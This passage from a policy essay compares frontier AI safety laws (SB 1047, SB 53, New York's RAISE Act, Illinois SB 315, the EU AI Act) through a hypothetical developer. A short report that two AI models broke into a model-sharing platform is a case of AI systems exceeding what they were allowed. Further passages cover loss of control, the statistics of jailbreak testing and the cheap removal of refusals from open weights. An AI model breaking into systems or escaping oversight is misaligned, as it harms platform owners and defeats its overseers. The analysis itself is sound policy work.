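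The ban on release used neither phrase, and it survived. Larkfield would still have had to decide whether the danger its biologists couldn't rule out was an "unreasonable risk", and the benefits of an open release might have counted in Larkfield's favour under either text. But the state's case would have become harder. A prosecutor can show that tests fall short of assurance by pointing to the gap in them, but to show that a release carried an unreasonable risk, she has to address the danger itself. The change from "can" to "will" made this harder still, because whether a model will cause harm also depends on who gets hold of it and what they want.

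Calvin gave the bill sponsors' reasons for the amendment in his overview. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody could foresee every potential harm. He also wrote that reasonable care would put the focus on testing and reducing risk, and that it was already the most common standard in tort law. The first reason describes the science fairly, but it also counts against the reasonable care standard. If models behave unexpectedly even when their developers are careful, then a developer's care gives the public less evidence about whether a model is safe.

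The amended bill also listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

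*Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) lists the new standard among the changes to a bill that Anthropic had helped reshape, but does not say outright that Anthropic proposed the wording. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It welcomed the clearer standard of care and the link between a company's liability and the quality of its safety protocol, which would give companies a reason to write effective protocols.

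Anthropic was more worried about the auditors, who would have to measure compliance with every requirement of the bill, including the duties of reasonable care, before anyone had been harmed. It didn't expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement but found the language ambiguous enough to be a concern. Anthropic had a point, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its plan, but normally a jury decides whether the plan was reasonable, after an accident has happened.

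Brookings thinks a misunderstanding helped to remove the reasonable assurance standard. Opponents had claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". The bill at the time required only reasonable assurance and expressly ruled out requiring full certainty. After the change to reasonable care, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody had to prove anything or prevent every harm. According to Brookings, the change probably made safety less rigorous but increased legal certainty, because reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent.

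The claim about rigour seems right, but the gain in certainty was probably smaller than it sounds. A developer can learn from centuries of cases how a court will reason, but can't learn specifics such as how many biologists to hire.

### What a thousand clean tests can support

Simple statistics show how hard it would be to reach reasonable assurance. Suppose Larkfield first offers its model from its own servers, with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get round the safeguards, and all fail.

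Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds p. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

After 1,000 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3 per cent per attempt, which can be estimated by dividing three by the number of clean tests. At that rate, a million attempts by the public would produce about 3,000 successes.

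This figure is an upper limit, and the true rate might be zero. A "success" here means only that the model answered a request it should have refused, and most such answers would never lead to an attack. Still, a lower rate would not be very reassuring. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the model has a 37 per cent chance of passing the whole test, and would then give about 1,000 harmful answers in a million attempts. To reduce the upper limit to one expected success per million attempts, Larkfield would need about three million tests without a success.

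Larkfield could automate that many, but automated tests are particularly unlikely to be independent. Suppose the original 1,000 attempts consist of 50 basic tricks, each reworded 20 times, and the rewording makes no difference. Larkfield then has only 50 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 per cent to about 6 per cent.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes in wording. A safe response to one version of a question may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will respond to another. The paper concludes that unsafe systems can pass certification based on benchmarks.

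The calculation also assumes that the public's attempts will resemble the testers'. But attackers drop prompts that fail, refine those that nearly work and share those that succeed, so a trick that no tester thought of can produce thousands of harmful answers within days.

Levy and Perl propose a better statistical certificate, in which a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and a tester calculates an upper bound on the system's actual rate. They report that the underlying method came within 1 per cent of the exact answer on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough to check exhaustively. But the method measures failures under random changes to the input, and Levy and Perl say explicitly that it does not cover deliberate attacks. Although it might help to certify a car's automatic brakes, it would not give Larkfield reasonable assurance against someone who wants a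 weapon.

Publishing the weights makes it more likely that someone will get past the safeguards. On its own servers, Larkfield can close an account after repeated questions about nerve agents and block a trick once somebody has found it. Once the weights are public, nobody limits or counts the attempts, and a user needs only one success. Most users wouldn't bother with repeated attempts, because they can cheaply train the refusals out of the model. The 0.3 per cent would then be irrelevant, since it measures safeguards that the user has removed. Larkfield would need to know what the model can do without them, but its biologists ran out of time to answer that question.

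Other industries can justify great confidence about rare outcomes because they don't rely on sampling alone. Levy and Perl point to aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the shortcut above, supporting that figure would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation relies instead on a development process in which engineers can trace the software back to exact requirements. At Oyster Creek, too, engineers knew something about how steel corrodes, so they could reason about the places they hadn't measured. Developers of frontier models have no comparable theory for predicting what a model will do in cases they haven't tested.

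Applied strictly, reasonable assurance could have blocked the open release of any model whose developer had serious unresolved doubts about its capabilities. This may partly explain why opponents treated the old standard as a demand for proof, even though the bill disclaimed one. There is a good case for such a strict rule when a release can't be reversed. But it would also have blocked harmless models whose developers couldn't show that they were harmless.

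### Does reasonable care mean anything without settled practice?

The difficulty with reasonable care is that there may be no agreed practice to compare a developer's conduct with. Crouse reports that eight of California's members of Congress thought it too early for standardised AI evaluations, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other agencies were still working on the standards. Anthropic, though more favourable to the bill, also told Newsom that best practices in AI safety were still a matter for original research. If nobody knows what good testing involves, a legal duty to test reasonably may give companies no guidance.

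The tug owners were in a similar position in 1928. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so Hand found no custom to apply. He held that where some had thought the device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right "and the others too slack". A court could treat AI developers the same way. If one of Larkfield's rivals has outside biologists fine-tune every model before publishing the weights, and the others don't, a judge could measure the others against that rival.

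The final SB 1047 required developers to publish their protocols, which would have made that comparison easier because a court could have read Larkfield's alongside its rivals'. It also required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST. The comparison with rivals was not conclusive, so Larkfield couldn't have escaped liability just by showing that they were equally lax.

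This answers the objection for precautions that resemble the radio. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand had good evidence that it would have saved the barges. Four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done so too if he had received a report like the later one. Some precautions for AI models are similar. A developer needs little research to see that it should protect its weights from thieves, keep its test results, and try fine-tuning a model before giving it to people who will certainly fine-tune it.

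How much testing is enough is a harder question. If Larkfield's biologists had worked for four months instead of two, they might have found the danger or written the same report at twice the price. A judge ruling after a disaster would know the danger was there and would have to try not to hold that knowledge against Larkfield. Numerical limits would help, but regulators haven't supplied them. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that practices might be settled enough for detailed rules in as little as two or three years. In 2026 Levy and Perl reviewed the main approaches in the European Union, China and the United States and found that none set a measurable level of acceptable risk.

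Courts are also slow. The barges sank in March 1928, and Hand ruled in July 1932. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. Larkfield might not learn how much testing it should have done until the judgment in its own case, years after other people had copied the weights.

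## Laws that hold developers to the safety plans they publish

After the veto, California's lawmakers stopped trying to define how safe a model must be before release. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its text.

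### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Only "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, need a safety framework. Smaller developers must publish a few basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but they aren't subject to the act's civil penalty.

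The size test counts revenue but not investment, so a start-up that had raised $3 billion and sold nothing would count as small. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the test in a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in a second analysis that September. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build risky models. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, had given the same warning. The warning is especially relevant to open weights, because dangerous weights can do as much harm when a small company publishes them as when a large one does.

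SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

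If a stranger attacks a string of hospitals with Larkfield's model and directs the model step by step, that last phrase seems to put the attack outside the definition, however much damage it does. The July draft was broader. It covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and counted the damage from a whole scheme or course of conduct together.

The definition also excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Larkfield could point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot.

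### What a large developer must publish

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards according to the results
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
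- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased weights against theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to serious safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight.

According to the committee's staff, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could satisfy the fifth item by writing that it doesn't use outside assessors.

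The second document is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish with new models.

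Developers may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the material, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Keeping promises and telling the truth

The enacted law also requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from one that doesn't. The July draft required developers only to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety protocol.

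SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law further bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans cover statements made outside the required documents, so a chief executive's misleading answer in a press interview could break the law.

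Lawmakers added an exception to SB 53 after July for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer needs to meet both conditions, so an honest but unreasonable belief isn't enough. The perjury clause in the early drafts of SB 1047 would not have penalized an officer who honestly believed a careless claim.

Suppose Larkfield announces that its model "cannot help anyone make a pathogen", although its biologists have told it that they don't know whether the model can. The claim is misleading, and Larkfield has no reasonable basis for it. Suppose it writes instead that outside experts spent two months trying to get the model to design a dangerous pathogen and failed. This is true, but it leaves out something a reader would want to know, that the model was still improving when the experts stopped. A court could well find the omission misleading.

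Under SB 53, people can therefore still argue about whether a developer was reasonable in what it said about its model, but the law sets no such test for the decision to release the model.

### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to conclude that its model is safe. The framework must describe how the company reviews its test results "as part of the decision" to release, but the act doesn't specify which results should prevent release or prohibit any level of risk. Strictly speaking, SB 53 therefore falls short of self-certification, because it sets no legal safety standard for the developer to certify against. A developer is accountable only for following its own rules and describing them truthfully.

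If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the July draft would have required the developer to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it reached the decision and any limitations in the assessments behind it. Like the draft, the enacted version allows such a release, but it doesn't require the explanation. The summary of test results should still reveal the danger to a careful reader.

The developer can also change its plan, which it must review once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but nobody has to approve the justification. A company could apparently satisfy this requirement by writing that a competitor had released a similar model and that keeping its old rule would put it at a disadvantage.

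### Why a vague plan is safer than a precise one

Larkfield could choose between two sentences for its framework. The first is "We will not publish a model's weights unless outside biologists, after fine-tuning it for four months, conclude that it gives no meaningful help with a pathogen." The second is "We consider the results of appropriate evaluations, including external evaluations where useful, before releasing a model."

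Larkfield's biologists had two months and reached no conclusion. Publishing the weights breaks the law if the framework contains the first sentence, but not if it contains the second, because Larkfield did consider the results. Larkfield therefore faces a penalty only if it made the stricter promise, even though the tests, the model and the danger are the same in both cases.

The ban on false statements also gives developers a reason to be vague, since "our testers examined the model extensively" is harder to disprove than "our testers spent 2,000 hours on the model," which is false if they spent 1,200.

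Changes to SB 53 during drafting made this worse. In July, the bill required a protocol that described the developer's testing procedures and safeguards "in specific detail", and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. By September, lawmakers had dropped the requirement of specific detail and the item on reproducibility, while making the duty to comply with the protocol explicit. The committee's staff listed simpler disclosure requirements among the changes made to address the opposition's concerns, and the trade groups wrote that they appreciated the change in the level of detail.

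The trade groups gave a respectable reason for wanting less detail, which was that published details could help criminals and foreign adversaries. Their letter is consistent with a wish to avoid binding promises, but it doesn't prove one. The companies' revisions to their safety plans are better evidence, since SB 53 requires companies to publish every material change and their reason for it. Replacing a number with the word "appropriate" would be consistent with a wish to avoid binding promises. But the company might have learned that the number was wrong, and a law that punished every weakened commitment would keep bad thresholds in place.

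The incentive also has limits. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a thousandth of what Larkfield spent on computing for this model, so the fine alone would hardly persuade it to weaken a promise it wanted to make. The embarrassment of a public finding that it broke its own safety rules would probably be a stronger reason. But some customers and employees want firm commitments, and a company that already has a precise framework can't quietly replace it with a vague one, though a company writing its first framework has no earlier version to be compared with.

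### New York and Illinois

New York came closest to limiting releases, but then retreated. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, she and legislative leaders used California's law as the framework.

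The New York Legislature's amending bill, *A. 9449*, removed the bar by repealing the whole original article and replacing it with one that has no rule about unreasonable risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes much of the replacement as similar to the California law, with several of New York's own provisions preserved. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also lowered the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

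On paper, New York may have banned unreasonably risky releases for about a week in March 2026. The original act was due to start on the ninetieth day after it became law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act was signed on 19 December 2025 and that on 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment moving the start to 1 January 2027. The ninetieth day was 19 March, eight days before she signed the amendment.

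New York's law mostly adds detail and supervision to what SB 53 requires. The framework covers the same ten subjects, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This restores some of what California took out and would make Larkfield's second sentence harder to defend. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the law. The office can write rules and consider further reporting or publication duties, so New York could demand fuller frameworks later without a new statute.

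New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a weaker check than a licence, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts and need not describe what the model can do. The act also gives the office no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

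The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies the disclosure statement and also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, have no financial interest in the developer and receive the same fee whatever the result. It can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. California's SB 53 had included an audit from 2030, but lawmakers removed it in the late amendments.

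The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's transparency duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. This avoids the problem Anthropic raised about SB 1047, whose auditors would have had to decide what reasonable care meant. It also means that an Illinois auditor can report that Larkfield broke a promise but can't fail it for promising too little. If Larkfield promises only "appropriate evaluations" in its framework, the auditor has almost nothing to measure the company against.

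| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Describes how it "approaches" the same ten |
| Filing needed to deploy | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every year |
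| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | None | None | None |

The Illinois act sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so the requirement seems to apply from 2027, a year before Illinois requires the framework that the report is supposed to draw on. In practice, large developers will already have a framework for California. The report's risk summaries must also be machine-readable, which should make it easier for outsiders to compare models.

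Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as substantially harmonized and as a de facto national standard. The second view seems more accurate for frameworks, because a company that releases one model nationwide will probably write one framework for it, and from 2027 that framework has to be detailed enough to satisfy New York's law.

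### Larkfield publishes its weights under SB 53

Larkfield became a large frontier developer when it started training, because its revenue was already above the threshold. It therefore had to publish a framework before it had a model to release. Putting the weights online counts as deployment, since the act's definition includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying".

Larkfield must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model. Writing up the basic facts takes an afternoon. The risk summaries are harder because they have to describe the biologists' inconclusive results fairly. Larkfield can withhold details of what the biologists tried, since these might help someone who wants to cause harm.

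If the framework contains only the vague sentence about appropriate evaluations, Larkfield can publish the weights, and could have done so even if the biologists had succeeded. Under SB 53, a company can lawfully release a model that demonstrably helps an expert make a pathogen, provided that its framework doesn't rule out the release and it doesn't mislead anyone about the results. Victims could still sue for negligence, because the act expressly leaves other law in place.

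Now suppose the framework contains the strict sentence. Larkfield can't publish the weights without breaking it, but it can delete the sentence. The 30-day rule seems to let it do this on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. The state would argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published, and that leaving the old promise on its website while ignoring it is misleading. Larkfield would be safer publishing the change first, and it could then release the model the same day.

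SB 53 contains few other rules about what happens to the weights after release. The framework's cybersecurity item covers only "unreleased" weights. Someone who downloads the model and trains its refusals away doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power they have used, and removing refusals takes very little. The modified model can therefore circulate without a framework or a transparency report, even though it may be more dangerous than the one Larkfield described.

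### Is disclosure worth having?

The Working Group argues for transparency by comparing AI developers to tobacco companies. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it, and AI developers likewise know the most about their models' risks. If developers have to publish what they know, outside experts and lawmakers can act on it. SB 53 couldn't have forced Larkfield to find the danger, but it would have required Larkfield to disclose the results once it had assessed the model under its framework.

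The law also makes a voluntary promise enforceable. Before SB 53, a company could publish a safety policy and ignore it with little legal risk. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, and warned that without it competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Supporting the bill was easy for Anthropic, since by its own account the bill formalised what it was already doing. The warning is still plausible, but SB 53 only partly addresses the problem, because a company under pressure from a rival can lawfully weaken its framework as long as it does so publicly.

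These laws would also produce evidence, which Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047. Lawmakers could use a few years of published frameworks and test results if they decided to write numerical limits. A judge in a negligence case could also use these documents, just as a judge could have used the protocols that SB 1047 would have made public.

One objection to these laws is that each developer chooses its own minimum. A careful company that publishes a strict plan is held to a higher standard than a careless company that publishes a loose one, even though the careless company needs the constraint more. The committee's September analysis notes that model cards already varied widely in detail, which could give the false impression that some models were inherently safer than others. A vague report may make it hard for readers to tell whether a model is safe or dangerous. The legislature's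 findings say that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the operative text doesn't require that care before a release.

Disclosure is also a weak check on an open release, because SB 53 lets Larkfield publish the report and the weights at the same time. A virologist who read the report that day and saw that the company had misunderstood its results would be too late to stop the downloads.

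## How the EU has providers assess systemic risk themselves

Like SB 53, the European Union's AI Act requires a company to tell the truth about a dangerous model, and it also requires the company to reduce the danger. But the company, which the Act calls the provider, judges for itself whether it has done enough, and it can release the model without anyone's approval. These rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

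### Which models have systemic risk

The strictest duties cover only models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the leading models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or its effects on areas such as public health, security and fundamental rights. Unlike the Californian definition, the Act's sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

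According to *Article 51*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, a model enters this class if technical tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. As in California, computing power serves as a shortcut. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Steptoe, another law firm. That is a tenth of California's threshold and a twentieth of the amount used to train Larkfield's model.

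*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text as amended to July 2026, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The deadline is early because developers have to plan and allocate their computing power before they train, according to *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, as published by Mishcon de Reya. Larkfield had to find $1 billion for this model, so it would have known at about the time it approved the budget that the model would pass 10^25 operations. The Commission would therefore hear about the model months before anyone could download it.

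The provider can attach arguments that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider has to prove this, and if its arguments aren't well enough substantiated, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment of such a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

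Here officials do rule on a provider's claims about risk, but they decide only which duties apply. A provider whose claims they reject can still release its model.

### Four duties and a lost exemption

The first extra duty in *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, is to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and track and report serious incidents. The fourth duty, as summarised by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, is to protect the model against digital and physical attack. The Act gives no figure for how far a provider must reduce a risk.

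Under the Act, open-source developers who meet certain conditions don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. A model with systemic risk loses both exemptions, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the EU's guidance by one of its vice-chairs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional duties for models with systemic risk apply to open-source models too. In either case, open-source developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

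Under these rules, Larkfield therefore has to do the same assessment whether it publishes its model's weights or keeps the model on its own servers.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Article 55 is too short for a safety team to plan its work from. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the legal duties into a procedure.

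The provider first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. Then, before releasing a model, it identifies the risks that the model could pose. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

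The provider must also look for other systemic risks, using a long list of examples that includes major accidents and threats to democracy. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

The provider then analyses the risk by testing the model, working out how each scenario could unfold, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". The rules for the tests are stricter. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the scenario, and they should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

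The provider then compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For each of the four risks above, it must have divided the model's possible capabilities into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method works. It must also add a safety margin in case tests underestimated the model or users get round the safeguards. The AI Office neither sets nor approves the criteria. Samwald and colleagues give no number for the margin and don't define an acceptable level of risk.

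If the provider finds the risks acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise it must make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling the model, and then repeat the assessment. SB 53 has no such rule. The EU procedure is closer to true self-certification because the provider must reach a conclusion about safety and act on it.

The Code tries to limit managers' conflict of interest by dividing responsibility within the company. It recommends that a committee of the board oversee the process and that the executives who run research or products manage the risks. Under this arrangement, another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not be in charge of research or products. The head of product still has a large say, but at least one senior executive does not have to meet a launch date. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility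 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these rules, concentrates on this division because it found the greatest need for clarification there.

### What the AI Office sees, and when

The provider records its decision in a Model Report, where it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, name the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision. The report also includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Requiring samples is sensible because officials can read them to see whether the testers really tried.

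| Step | Deadline under the Act and the Code | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Two weeks after the provider learns that the model will pass the threshold | Information showing that it meets the threshold |
| Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | The unredacted framework, within five business days of its approval inside the company |
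| Risk assessment | Before release | Nothing yet |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | The report, redacted only where national security law requires it |
| Routine update | Every six months for the provider's most capable models, with exceptions | The updated report |
| Serious incident | Two to 15 days after the provider learns that its model was involved | An initial report |

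The AI Office thus sees the framework before the release, but it may not see the evidence about the model until release day. If it believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and deliver the rest, including the test results, up to three weeks later.

Outside evaluators must test the model before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, or about as safe. SB 1047's early drafts had a similar rule, under which a developer could rely on a competitor's certificate. The Code is stricter because the provider must know enough about the earlier model to have assessed it fully itself, which includes having its weights. Larkfield couldn't use a rival's hosted model as its reference. But a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever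 having gone through the procedure, unless there are reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

The second exception applies when a provider looks for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days is a sufficient search. The provider must then take the missing evidence into account when it judges the risk, but it doesn't have to wait for an evaluator to become available. Evaluators can't veto a release either, though the provider must include any available evaluator reports in its own report, as far as confidentiality allows.

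After release, the provider has to update its report if it has reason to believe its justification no longer holds, such as an accident or a better testing method. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

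### Who signed the Code

A provider that signs the Code can follow it to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used other methods. That certainty is incomplete because, under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A company that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same legal duties. Under Article 55, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, unless it follows an official European standard that covers those duties. In practice, it would have to design its own procedure and convince the AI Office that it satisfies Article 55. A company might prefer this because its safety programme is excellent but unusual, or because it hopes to do less than the code requires.

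The Commission's list of September 2026 names 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta didn't sign any of the Code, objecting that it would hold back innovation and accusing Europe of "heading down the wrong path" (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek isn't on the list either. Meta and DeepSeek have both published the weights of powerful models, so the Code doesn't bind two of the developers for whom a mistaken assessment would be hardest to correct.

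### The Commission's powers and its first requests

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to check a provider's conclusions itself. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes its powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain the access it needs to do so, and Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, such as taking a model off the market. The Commission can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

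*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This isn't pre-release approval, because providers don't have to wait for an evaluation that the Commission hasn't started.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) date them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes requests to model providers under Article 91 as legally binding, and each must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may ignore a simple request from the AI Office if it concerns an AI system, such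 as a finished product.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security. Arab48 may have merged two sets of replies, in which case far fewer companies had to answer questions about safety. It also noted that a request does not mean the Commission has found that anyone broke the law. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI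 and Anthropic about safety incidents.

As far as is known, the Commission has therefore mostly asked questions, which is a reasonable way to begin but gives little indication of whether it would ever order a company to withdraw a model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes pressure from both sides. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission in a letter to use its powers early, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". President Trump, on the other hand, had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a large fine for Google under a different law.

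Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI may still have reported the breach on time. The Code gives a company five days from when it learns of its model's involvement, so a company could publish a blog post on the second day and still meet the deadline by reporting to the AI Office on the fifth.

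### Larkfield assesses its model

Suppose Larkfield signs the Code and notifies the Commission before training begins. It doesn't argue that the model is an exception, because it expects it to be one of the most capable in the world. It now has four weeks to adopt a framework. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, draws on both the Code and SB 53, so Larkfield could try to satisfy the EU and California with the same text.

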